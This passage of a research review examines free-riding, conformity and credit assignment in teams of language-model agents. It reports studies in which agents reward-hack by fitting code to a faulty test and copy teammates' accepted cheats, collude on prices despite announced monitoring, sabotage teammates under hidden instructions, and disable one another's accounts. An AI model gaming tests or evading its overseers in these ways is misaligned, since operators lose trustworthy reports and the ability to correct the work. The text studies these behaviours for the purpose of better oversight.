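Another simulation had 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of those whose agents earned more. Welfare in the public goods game, measured from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best, ended at 65% with groups of four and 4% with groups of 64. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, the corresponding figures were 91% and 15%. Self-interested strategies came to dominate the larger groups.

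This does not show that aggregate monitoring fails in large groups, because no group saw individual actions. The incentives also changed with group size. The multiplier was always 2, so a contribution returned half its value to the contributor in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Even agents with complete records of individual actions would have had a stronger incentive to free-ride in the larger groups.

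### Being told that someone is watching

An agent that can see everyone's contributions can infer that the others see its own. If its behavior changes, the cause could be what it learns about its teammates or its belief that they are watching. Corgnet and colleagues separated these effects in people by making peer monitoring visible or invisible. With language models, an experimenter can tell an agent that it is being observed without giving it any information about the others.

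In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had agents play one-round prisoner's dilemmas. They told some agents that future opponents would see their choice, and others that it would be anonymous and unrecorded. Telling agents that their choice would be seen raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in small reasoning models and 3.9 points in models trained only to follow instructions. Each kind of model had 1,000 trials, split evenly between public and private, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the first effect is fairly clear but the second could be zero. There was no later round in which a good reputation could help, so the reasoning models were responding to the announcement itself.

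Announced monitoring had a weaker effect on agents that set prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) had two agents running on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 compete for 300 periods, and measured collusion by profit, with 0 for full competition and 1 for monopoly profit. Each row in the table averages 20 repetitions.

| What the prompt adds | Profit gain | 95% interval |
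|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.58 |
| Someone will monitor your behaviour | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.46 |
| Someone will monitor your thoughts | 0.44 | 0.21 to 0.67 |
| Someone will monitor both | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.43 |

Announcing that someone would monitor behaviour may have reduced collusion by about a third, but the intervals overlap so much that the true effect could be zero. Announcing that someone would monitor only the agents' written reasoning made no difference. Fines imposed by another AI agent also had little effect, with a profit gain of 0.39. Because the agents cooperated at customers' expense, these results show that a team can work together well at something its overseer wants to prevent.

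Being watched may change the style of agents' work more than its substance. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among four copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. Depending on the debate, the instructions said that it was monitored by researchers, an unnamed observer, an AI auditor or nobody, or that researchers were its audience but were not monitoring it. The main measure was the increase in word variety from the first round to the last.

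Word variety rose by 24.9% when researchers were monitoring and 20.6% when nobody was, but this difference was not statistically significant. The only two conditions that differed significantly were monitoring by researchers and an audience that did not monitor, where variety rose by 17.7%. Messages to that audience were also about 3% longer than the others. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo suggest that human observers have a stronger effect than AI ones, but the results with the AI auditor did not differ significantly from any other condition. When they read the debates, they found the same arguments throughout, but monitored agents were more likely to put them in numbered lists.

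For the billing team, a line in the prompt saying that the operator reviews every test run might therefore lead the reviewer to write a tidier report without leading to more tests. The operator can check this by comparing the number of bugs caught with and without the line.

### Matching averages without matching individuals

Groups of AI agents sometimes contribute about as much as groups of people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on large networks. Each player saw what its neighbours had done and earned in the last round. Llama 4, the model that matched people best, reproduced the early fall in people's cooperation and its later levelling off.

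The agents varied much less than people in how often they cooperated. On one network, where every player had four neighbours, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points between individuals. The agents cooperated in 29.1% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. As a benchmark, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues simulated players who all cooperated with the same fixed probability in every round. In two of the four settings, these simulated players came closer to the human distribution than the language-model agents did.

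The agents also followed different rules from people. After defecting, people were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had cooperated, but agents on the network with four neighbours each were less likely to do so. Replacing 20% of the agents with random players brought some of the distributions closer to the human ones but did not correct the agents' rules.

Such groups can match human averages partly because many different sets of individuals produce the same average. Cooperation is 37% whether 37% of players always cooperate and the rest never do, or every player cooperates in 37% of rounds. The researchers also chose Llama 4 from the nine models because its average was the closest, so the match was partly a result of selection. Differences between copies of one model with the same prompt come from random sampling, their position in the network and what happens to them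 during the game, rather than from upbringing or temperament. Training models to be helpful assistants may narrow the range of behaviour further.

The lack of individual differences among agents also affects the variance between teams. If teams of four consisted of independent players with these standard deviations, the standard deviation of team averages would be 8.5 points for people and about 3.5 for agents, a sixfold difference in variance. Human experiments may therefore overstate how much teams of identical agents differ before any feedback. But copies that respond in the same way to the same signal could all follow one early chance event. Similar averages for people and agents would not establish either possibility.

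### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured whether groups differ more from one another when their members see individual contributions than when they see only the total. An experiment to test this would run many independent groups under each kind of feedback and specify in advance that its main outcome is the variance between group averages.

If group averages are roughly normal, an experiment with 200 groups per condition would have about an 80% chance of detecting a variance 1.5 times as large in one condition as in the other. If groups settle near zero or full contribution, a test that reshuffles whole groups between conditions would be safer. With four agents per group and ten rounds, 200 groups would need 8,000 model calls per condition. Ilami and Heydari made about 216,000 calls, enough for 27 such conditions.

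The basic comparison needs two conditions, one in which agents see the total and one in which they see a list of individual contributions. A third condition could show each agent a list from a different group, in the same format, so that teammates would no longer react to one another or see the same information. If groups diverged when shown their own lists but not when shown these, the likely cause would be teammates reacting to one another. A fourth condition could show agents only the total but tell them that their teammates see each contribution, which would separate the effect of being observed from the effect of seeing what others contribute.

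The agents should run at the temperature their operator would use, and the experiment should cover several current models, including teams that mix them. Contributions in round one, before any feedback, would show whether the conditions started with equal variance, which they did not in Croson's experiment.

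## Free-riding and the spread of behaviour in working teams of language-model agents

Besides keeping its tokens, an agent on a working task can fall short by duplicating a teammate's work, adopting a teammate's conclusion without checking it, or stopping work. In each case, the team gets less than expected for its size.

### Many agents, few independent answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how much independent evidence a team gains from each extra member. Teams of up to 30 agents answered questions separately, then revised their answers twice after reading their teammates' answers. In the formula for the equivalent number of independent agents, N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], they let the correlation depend on team size, with ρ = cN^(−β), which gives

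effective team size = N/[1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)].

Here c sets the level of correlation, and β sets how quickly it falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c, however many agents the operator adds. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size grows ever more slowly, and if β is at least 1, it grows in proportion to N.

On hard arithmetic problems, debating copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B had a c of 0.57 and a β close to 0, so 30 of them were worth about 1.8 independent agents. Agents that reread only their own earlier answers had a c of 0.34 and a β of 0.25, so 30 of them were worth about six. Accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 16 points with debate and 18 points with rereading. A third group, which read teammates' answers to unrelated questions, did about as well as the rereading agents, so the benefit of debate seems to come from having another try,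 not from what teammates write. Mixing three model families lowered c to 0.35, which raises the ceiling from about 1.8 to 2.9 independent agents.

When the correlation is held constant (β = 0), the same curve gives correlations of 0.56 to 0.85 for debating models and 0.02 to 0.35 for human groups. The human data include Maximilien Ringelmann's 1913 rope-pulling measurements, in which each person pulled less hard in larger groups. Bertalanič and Fortuna warn that the resemblance is only structural, and they do not claim that agents loaf. Debating agents can all work at full effort and still arrive at the same answer.

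Moreover, the human figures come from fitting the curve to group output, not from measuring correlations between group members. Ringelmann's 0.12 means that eight people pulled with about 54% of their combined individual strength. Loafing and poor coordination would both produce that loss, even if the pullers' efforts were uncorrelated. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI agents are several times more alike than people.

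High agreement can also be harmless. A small reasoning model that answered 87% of one multiple-choice set correctly on its own reached an agreement of 0.98 in debate. When all the agents have the right answer, the extra ones only waste tokens. An operator who mistook this redundancy for free-riding might demand more work from each agent, when it would be better to use fewer agents or different models.

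### Copying a teammate and withholding effort

Shehata and Li tested for loafing in agents with imaginary teammates. Each model had to link three facts scattered through system logs to find an identification code, and every prompt also suggested a wrong code. Some prompts added that a named AI auditor would evaluate the answer. Others named two, three or five auditors who had supposedly already agreed on the wrong code. The loafing rate is the share of answers that gave the suggested wrong code. The table gives its range across three kinds of background text.

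| Model | No auditor | One auditor, no verdict | Two auditors who agree | Five auditors who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0–2% | 0–4% | 17–28% | 5–11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1–7% | 46–74% | 37–60% |

This pattern looks more like conformity than a bystander effect, which is Shehata and Li's term for it. The bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. A single auditor without a verdict changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. Five auditors reduced accuracy less than two did, but this is hard to interpret because the mix of auditors also varied with their number. Still, the models clearly responded much more to the claimed agreement than to the mere presence of others.

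The ninth combination comes closer to withheld effort. When the background text was a conversation, naming one auditor cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong code in only 7% of cases. In most of its failures it gave neither code, which Shehata and Li call disengagement. Social pressure may not fully explain this, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right code in only about half of these conversations even with no auditor.

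The difference between copying and withholding effort matters for the billing team because each needs a different fix. If a broken patch goes out, the reviewer may have repeated the coder's claim that the tests passed, or it may never have started the review. The patch is the same in both cases, but an individual record can show whether the reviewer read the coder's claim, reached a verdict and ran any tests. A reviewer that copies should give its verdict before it sees the coder's, while one that does nothing needs a required list of checks. Shehata and Li also point out that a system that sends only low-confidence answers to a human will tend to catch disengagement and miss copying, because an agent that copies an error also adopts the group's confidence in it.

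Written reasoning is a less reliable record of an agent's work than a log of test runs. With no auditors and one kind of background text, GPT-5.4 found the right code every time but wrote down almost none of its derivation. An operator who took a sparse explanation as a sign of loafing would have been wrong every time. Operators can avoid this mistake only by knowing how much the model writes when it works alone.

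### Whether access to teammates' work helps

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more favourable case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. These agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million.

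About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The swarm's agents built tools and specialised, but they also chose where to look, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from seeing one another's work. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, which suggests that an operator could benefit from running both methods.

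Agents shared information less well when one member held the decisive facts. Anthropic had groups of four choose between two options, such as job candidates, where the facts that everyone knew favoured the worse one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, while groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time and groups running on other models 17% to 36%. In similar studies of people, members often don't mention what only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree. This differs from free-riding because the member gains nothing by keeping the fact to itself, though it looks the same to an overseer because the member has contributed less than it could. A bonus for effort would therefore be an ill-suited remedy.

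### One weak or faulty member

Theory suggests that an overseer needs less information about individuals when the parts of a job complement one another, because one bad part spoils the result no matter who made it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, tested how much damage one member can do to a software team by replacing one member at a time with a weaker model. The team had a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality tester.

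A weak engineer made the project fail, while a weak manager, architect or tester lowered the share of features completed. But a weak tester also made the team look more efficient, because it found fewer faults and so caused less rework, and the team wrote more code per token.

Xu and colleagues also compared teams made up entirely of one model, using ten models and ten runs each. Some teams used many tokens and wrote a lot of code without completing a single feature, so neither total showed that they were failing. Token use by each member was more informative. Compared with a team that completed everything, some members of the failing teams used far more tokens and others far fewer. The variance across the five members was high in these teams and low in successful ones. This is a rare case where within-team variance in an individual signal helped to identify bad teams. However, Xu and colleagues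 needed a successful team for comparison, and the models differed in many other ways.

With several weak members, performance was close to the product of their separate effects. If one weak member alone cuts completion to 80% of the benchmark and another alone cuts it to 70%, the two together cut it to about 56%, which is lower than with the weakest member alone. This match is weaker evidence for the rule when the engineer is weak, because completion is then near zero whatever the others do.

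A team might notice such a member without the operator's help. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), four agents made soup together in a simulated kitchen for three minutes. In most conditions, hidden instructions made one of them, Player 2, misbehave about 30% of the time while it kept chatting cooperatively. It broke its promises, took over teammates' jobs or left ingredients in inconvenient places.

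In at least 88% of these episodes, a teammate directed a correction at Player 2, but this often didn't help. Teams recovered best when one message both named Player 2 and described the problem. Such messages appeared in 61% of episodes with broken promises but in only 31% of those with misplaced ingredients, where the cause came several steps before the visible delay. In the misplaced-ingredient episodes, the agents tended to repeat their instruction to Player 2.

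Heo and colleagues also varied the teammates' prompt. The weaker version told them to point out bottlenecks, and the stronger version also told them to identify who was responsible.

| Player 2's behaviour | Soups with the weaker prompt | Soups with the stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Breaks promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over others' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

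With the stronger prompt, teams made 2.1 more soups when Player 2 misplaced ingredients and 3.0 fewer when nothing was wrong. If those were the only two possibilities, the prompt would raise average output only if more than 59% of teams had a member who misplaced ingredients. Agents given this prompt blamed teammates for ordinary delays, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. These figures come from 30 episodes per cell. Averaged over all three kitchen layouts, teams with the weaker prompt made 7.4 soups when Player 2 cooperated and 4.7 when Player 2 misplaced ingredients, so the true trade-off may be less severe.

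Suspicion can do more damage when agents see what a teammate did but not why. Anthropic told each of three agents to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about one another. They soon assumed that someone was deliberately interfering and began disabling one another's accounts and programs. Nearly all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or without a settlement.

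### Whether a senior agent checks what it receives

Many teams leave the checking to a lead agent that combines the others' reports. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, put eight models in senior roles and altered the material their subordinates supplied. Agents playing a judge received a false statement that the case record contradicted, and repeated it as fact in only 2.9% of rulings. Agents writing a parliamentary report did worse. Depending on the model, 20% to 65% of the witness claims they cited appeared without either of the two limitations the witness had attached.

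In the third role, agents decided whether to accept a scientific paper. Three vague reviews argued against the decision the paper had actually received, and one detailed review argued for it. The agents followed the vague majority in 20% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Some of them would have made that decision anyway, so Xie and colleagues also asked each model to decide from the paper alone. Compared with that baseline, the vague majority raised the rate by 17 percentage points on average, ranging from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 47 points for GLM-5.3. Adding a second senior agent helped little, because it agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases.

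An overseer can therefore have a separate report from every agent and still rely on little more than how many agents hold each view. Reminding the senior agents of their duties cut majority-following from 48% to 28%, and it also cut their agreement with a well-argued majority from 99% to 91%.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents imitate what they see. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code to fit the test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

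When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, a shared file showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, and some problems may invite cheating more than others, which could explain part of the gap. A later experiment avoided this difficulty by using planted records, and adding one accepted cheat to them raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

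The 44% cheating rate among single agents (30 of 68) is high because the instructions stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Describing the scoring rule was therefore enough to produce cheating that other agents could copy.

Cheats still spread after they were caught. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% of agents still copied it, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission, but that the code also shows them how to cheat and stays visible after the cheat is rejected.

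Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the cheat was accepted than afterwards. When the record didn't label the cheat, 20% of agents cheated after a warning in the team chat, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each containing one planted cheater. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of this gap may reflect differences between networks, since all agents in a network had the same problem and the same policy on warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

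Models also differ greatly in how readily they cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, often adopted cheats from a teammate's code, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. A low rate of copying doesn't prove honesty, because an agent may not recognise a cheat or be able to reproduce it.

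Hu and colleagues found that coordinating agents tended to send more work to the agents that cheated, though the coordinators did not cheat themselves. This is a further problem for individual monitoring, because if individual scores come from a test that agents can cheat on, the cheaters look like the best workers.

Only hearing about a peer's cheating may have little effect on an agent. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) told agents working alone that a peer had edited a protected test, and that the edit had either gone unpunished or been blocked. Three frontier models made no such edits in 104 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the true rate is probably below 3%. These agents read a report of misconduct, whereas Vaid's saw working code, often labelled as approved. In some runs, Zhang also set stricter rules, telling agents that a peer's behaviour did not give them permission to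 do the same.

Visibility can also spread good conduct. Zhang describes an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which exploits spread through the infrastructure shared by large swarms of research agents, while other agents began to report the cheating and enforce norms. According to Vaid, the agents that reported the cheating had no tools to stop it.

### From imitation to differences between teams

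Vaid's figures allow a rough calculation of how imitation affects the variation in cheating between teams. Suppose each agent cheats unprompted with probability 7%, the rate for agents working alone, or 33%, the rate in the first round of Vaid's teams. In the next round, each agent cheats with probability 94% if anyone on its team cheated and 4% if nobody did. The last two columns give the standard deviation across teams of the share of agents that cheat, first with imitation and then for independent agents with the same average rate of cheating.

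| Unprompted cheating | Team size | Teams with a cheat to copy | Average cheating next round | ρ | Spread with imitation | Spread if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4 | 25% | 27% | 0.78 | 40 points | 22 points |
| 7% | 16 | 69% | 66% | 0.77 | 42 points | 12 points |
| 33% | 4 | 80% | 76% | 0.71 | 38 points | 21 points |
| 33% | 16 | 99.8% | 94% | 0.02 | 7 points | 6 points |

In the first three rows, some teams happen to start with a cheat and others don't, and imitation turns that chance difference into a large one. In the last row, nearly every team has a cheat to copy, so cheating spreads in nearly all of them, and the average is very poor but the teams hardly differ. Peer feedback therefore makes teams diverge most when the first act of cheating is neither very rare nor almost certain.

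Habits that agents share from the start don't add to this spread, but they can make every team fail at once. These habits can be very specific. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name.

Whether correlation hurts a team's average performance depends on how the members' work combines. Suppose two reviewers each miss a bug 20% of the time, and one catch is enough. If they are independent, both miss it 4% of the time, but if one always copies the other, both miss it 20% of the time. Correlation helps when both members must succeed, as with a coder and a tester. If each succeeds 80% of the time, the pair succeeds 64% of the time if they are independent and 80% if they always succeed or fail together.

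Hiding teammates' code would stop agents from copying it but also from building on it, and some agents would still cheat unprompted. Vaid instead recommends that the system label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Honest agents should also be able to warn the team before code is accepted, and to have a mistaken acceptance reversed.

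## Multi-agent learning with individual rewards and team rewards

A deployed agent reacts to monitoring only through the text it reads. During training, the monitoring signal is the reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights. The algorithm makes behavior that preceded a high reward more likely, so whether an operator measures each agent or the team as a whole affects how the agents behave beyond a single session.

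A team reward gives every agent the same score for the joint result, while an individual reward scores each agent on its own behaviour or contribution. Working out each agent's contribution from a joint result is called credit assignment. A team reward need not encourage shirking the way a share of revenue does, but it contains little information about what any one agent did.

### How much of a team score comes from one agent

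Suppose a team's score is the sum of n independent contributions, each with variance v. The score then has variance nv, and each agent's contribution accounts for 1/n of it. If every agent in a team of ten is rewarded with the team's score, an agent's own actions explain 10% of the variation in its reward. The other 90% comes from its teammates and is noise for that agent's learning. Such noise also lowers the best bonus rate in economic models.

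The noise that teammates add to a team reward slows learning. Suppose one of an agent's two actions adds 1 point more to the reward than the other, and each teammate's contribution has a standard deviation of 5 points. With one teammate, the agent needs about 400 episodes, half with each action, to estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.5. With nine teammates, it needs about 3,600.

A team reward can also require a lot of communication to deliver. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives the example of a large data network, where every router would need to receive a measurement of the entire network's throughput at every step.

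### The difference reward

The difference reward removes the teammates' noise by comparing the actual result with the result the team would have had without the agent:

D_i = G(all agents) − G(agent i removed or replaced by a default).

G is the team's score. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* uses the name "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.

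If agent i contributes 12 points and its teammates 48, then G is 60, G without the agent is 48, and D_i is 12. If the agent switches to an action worth 15 points, both G and D_i rise by 3. Any change in the agent's action changes both by the same amount, because it cannot affect G without the agent. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out that any reward that subtracts a term the agent cannot affect stays aligned with the team's goal. In the additive example, the agent's own action now explains all of the variation in its reward instead of a tenth.

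The teammates' noise cancels only if the comparison holds their contributions fixed. If the operator runs the team of ten again without agent i, the nine teammates make fresh random choices and their noise enters twice. The difference then has variance 19v, and the agent's action explains only about 5% of it, half as much as under the team reward. Language models normally choose their words at random, so an operator who reruns a team of them has to average over several reruns.

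*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tested whether it helps to hold random noise fixed when comparing outcomes. A single agent chose between a path where its later action determined the reward and a path where the reward depended on luck. When every reward contained a lot of random noise, a method that held the noise fixed beat all the alternatives. Without that noise, several alternatives did as well or better.

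*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) tested difference rewards in teams of three by corrupting the reward values. Difference rewards withstood ordinary random noise well, but deleting some of the values led to wrong estimates, especially in a task with frequent rewards.

The choice of default also affects how much credit an agent gets. If the billing team can't release a patch without a reviewer, removing the reviewer blocks every patch, so the difference reward credits even a careless reviewer with the full value of each one. If the default is instead a reviewer that approves everything, the actual reviewer gets credit only for the bugs it catches. Either default can be used to train the reviewer, because both rank its actions in the same order, but whether the reviewer appears to contribute more than the coder depends heavily on which default is used.

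Difference rewards don't have to add up to the team's score. If two reviewers both catch a bug, removing either one doesn't change the score, so each gets zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit, because it averages an agent's added value over all the orders in which the agents could have joined the team. Computing it exactly for ten agents requires the scores of all 1,024 possible subteams. The difference reward requires only ten extra evaluations, one per agent, but even those are impossible when the operator can't replay the task.

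### When an individual reward harms the team

A simpler individual reward is based on each agent's own measured output. This can work against the team, as in Checkers, a two-player game from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017). A wall of lemons separates the players from some apples. The first player scores 10 points for the team by eating an apple and loses 10 by eating a lemon, while the second scores or loses only 1. The team does best if the second player clears the lemons and leaves the apples to its teammate, even though eating lemons lowers its own score.

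In the experiments, the players shared a team reward. If each had received only its own points, the second player would have learned to eat apples and avoid lemons, because it gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for a lemon. The team would end up with 9 fewer points for each apple it took from its teammate. The difference reward corrects both mistakes. It is 1 − 10 = −9 for an apple that the teammate would otherwise have eaten, and −1 − (−10) = 9 for a lemon that the teammate would otherwise have had to eat.

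Teams of language models have a similar problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes lead agents that get a bonus for running subagents in parallel and learn to start ones that do no useful work. The developers of one such system, Kimi, limited this by adding a reward for finishing and a measure that distinguishes real parallel progress from padding.

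### How many trials a team score requires

Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how the cost of learning from a team reward grows with the team. In their simplest case, each of n agents has two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other 0, and the learning algorithm sees only the average. One trial can produce n + 1 different averages, so m trials can distinguish at most (n + 1)ᵐ cases. But there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of right actions. They proved that in the worst case an algorithm needs at least

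m = (0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1)

trials to come close to the best result. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights, that is about 2,800 trials. If each agent saw its own reward, one trial would be enough, because an agent that tried its first action and earned nothing would know that the second was right. In more general problems, where agents affect their neighbours and rewards are noisy, the number of trials needed with individual rewards grows only with the logarithm of n.

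For ten agents, however, the formula gives less than one trial, so the result is a concern for very large teams but places no useful limit on a team of three or ten.

The algorithm in Bagnell and Ng's positive result uses individual rewards to learn how the environment works, then chooses the joint behaviour that maximises the team's total reward rather than each agent's own. Bagnell and Ng also tried training agents directly on rewards from their own neighbourhood, in a simulated ring of computers where one failure makes neighbouring failures more likely. This took about as many examples with over 100 agents as with a few, while the number needed with the team reward grew roughly in proportion to the team's size. But training on neighbourhood rewards isn't guaranteed to find the best joint behaviour. An operator can avoid that risk by measuring individuals while still optimising the team's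 result.

### The lazy agent and value decomposition

Sunehag and colleagues found that a single learner trained on one team reward to control two players could end up with one active player and one idle one. They call the idle player a "lazy agent". In their example, two football players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shooter first. The team tends to do worse when the other player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

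The idle player stops trying because its attempts lower the team reward. This differs from free-riding as economists describe it. The player saves no effort by being idle, and it receives the full team reward. A difference reward wouldn't solve this directly, since it ranks the player's actions in the same order as the team reward does. The weaker player needs practice, but the training process doesn't reward it for practising.

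Their remedy, value decomposition, trains a network to predict the team's future reward as a sum of one term for each agent:

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂),

where hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far, and aᵢ is its next action. Training adjusts both terms so that their sum fits the team reward. In use, each agent picks the action with the highest value of its own term. The operator never measures an individual contribution, because the network infers it from many team results.

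In a game called Fetch, the team earned 3 points when a player picked up an object and 5 when a player delivered one, but the reward did not show which player had acted. The term that value decomposition learned for each player still rose mainly before that player's own deliveries. Across seven tasks, with ten training runs for each design, value decomposition clearly beat both a single learner controlling all the players and separate learners each trained on the raw team reward.

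In Fetch, one player still became idle when the map had a single narrow corridor and the players had separate networks. Giving them the same network solved this, because whatever one player learned, the other could do too. In Checkers, sharing a network caused problems because one player's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

A sum of separate terms for each agent also can't describe every team. For example, if a task succeeds only when exactly one of two agents acts, whether acting helps depends on what the other agent does. *COSAC* (2026), a method for assigning credit in teams of language models that work in sequence, includes a game of this kind to test whether adding terms for pairs of agents captures what separate terms miss.

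### Counterfactual baselines

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method related to the difference reward that requires neither a replay nor a default action. COMA trains a critic, a network that predicts the team's future reward from the full situation and every agent's action. An agent's credit is the critic's prediction for the action it took, minus the average prediction across all its possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to take each one, with its teammates' actions held fixed. Suppose the critic predicts 12 points if an agent attacks and 8 if it retreats, and the agent attacks 25% of the time. The average is 9, so attacking earns a credit of +3 and retreating earns −1.

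The COMA experiments used small battles in the video game StarCraft, where a separate agent controlled each unit and saw only that unit's surroundings. All the methods in the table learned from the same team reward. The central critic without COMA's baseline compares each result with the average for the whole situation rather than with what that one agent might have done instead.

| Battle | Separate learners (better of two versions) | Central critic without COMA's baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
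|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% ± 6 | 83% ± 5 | 87% ± 3 | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% ± 2 | 71% ± 9 | 81% ± 5 | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% ± 5 | 76% ± 1 | 82% ± 3 | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% ± 9 | 39% ± 5 | 47% ± 5 | 63% |

The figures are average win rates with 95% intervals. Better credit assignment raised the average win rate by 4 to 10 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. In the only battle with two kinds of unit, COMA won less often than a simple rule of advancing and concentrating fire.

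Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that teammates' random exploration can add variance to an agent's training updates in proportion to the number of agents. They also showed that COMA's baseline removes this variance, but not the variance from the agent's own exploration.

The remaining variance arises because rare actions can produce much larger updates than common ones. Suppose a reviewer runs the tests 90% of the time, and running them is worth 1 point more to the team than skipping them. With COMA's baseline, the credit is 0.1 for running the tests and −0.9 for skipping them. The standard training rule multiplies this credit by a measure of how the model's adjustable parameter affects the action's probability, here 0.1 for running and −0.9 for skipping. Each run therefore pushes the reviewer towards testing by 0.01, and each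 skip by 0.81. The average push is 0.09, but most of it comes from the rare skips. A baseline that puts 90% of its weight on skipping and 10% on running would make every push exactly 0.09.

Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimises this variance in general. The baseline made training steadier and improved results in StarCraft II and in simulated robots whose joints are separate agents.

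### Passive agents in teams of language models

Most methods for training teams of language models began by giving every agent the same team reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that two agents then receive the same learning signal even when one contributes little or does harm. It proposes a difference reward, which compares the team's result with and without one agent's contribution while keeping the other agent fixed.

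*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* studied two agents that used the same weights with different instructions. One planned, and the other was supposed to carry out the reasoning but became lazy. By late in training, the reasoning agent had almost no influence on later steps and mostly copied or summarised what the planner wrote. Sharing a network had cured the problem in Fetch, but evidently doesn't prevent laziness when instructions give the agents different roles.

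Training under the team reward also failed to help. The pair's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions against trivial replies raised it to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

The paper attributes part of the problem to the training algorithm, which divides each update by the number of turns in the run. If two correct runs begin the same way but one ends after 2 turns and the other after 6, each turn of the short run gets three times the weight. Runs with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter early in training, so the algorithm reinforced them. The paper argues that short runs also have the advantage when the answer is wrong, but its formula implies the opposite, because each turn of a short failure also gets more weight and training should discourage it more. The bias towards passivity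 should therefore come from the correct runs.

The full remedy stops dividing by the number of turns, adds credit for influencing the next step, and rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when this makes a correct answer more likely. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks for two model sizes.

| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
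|---|---|---|
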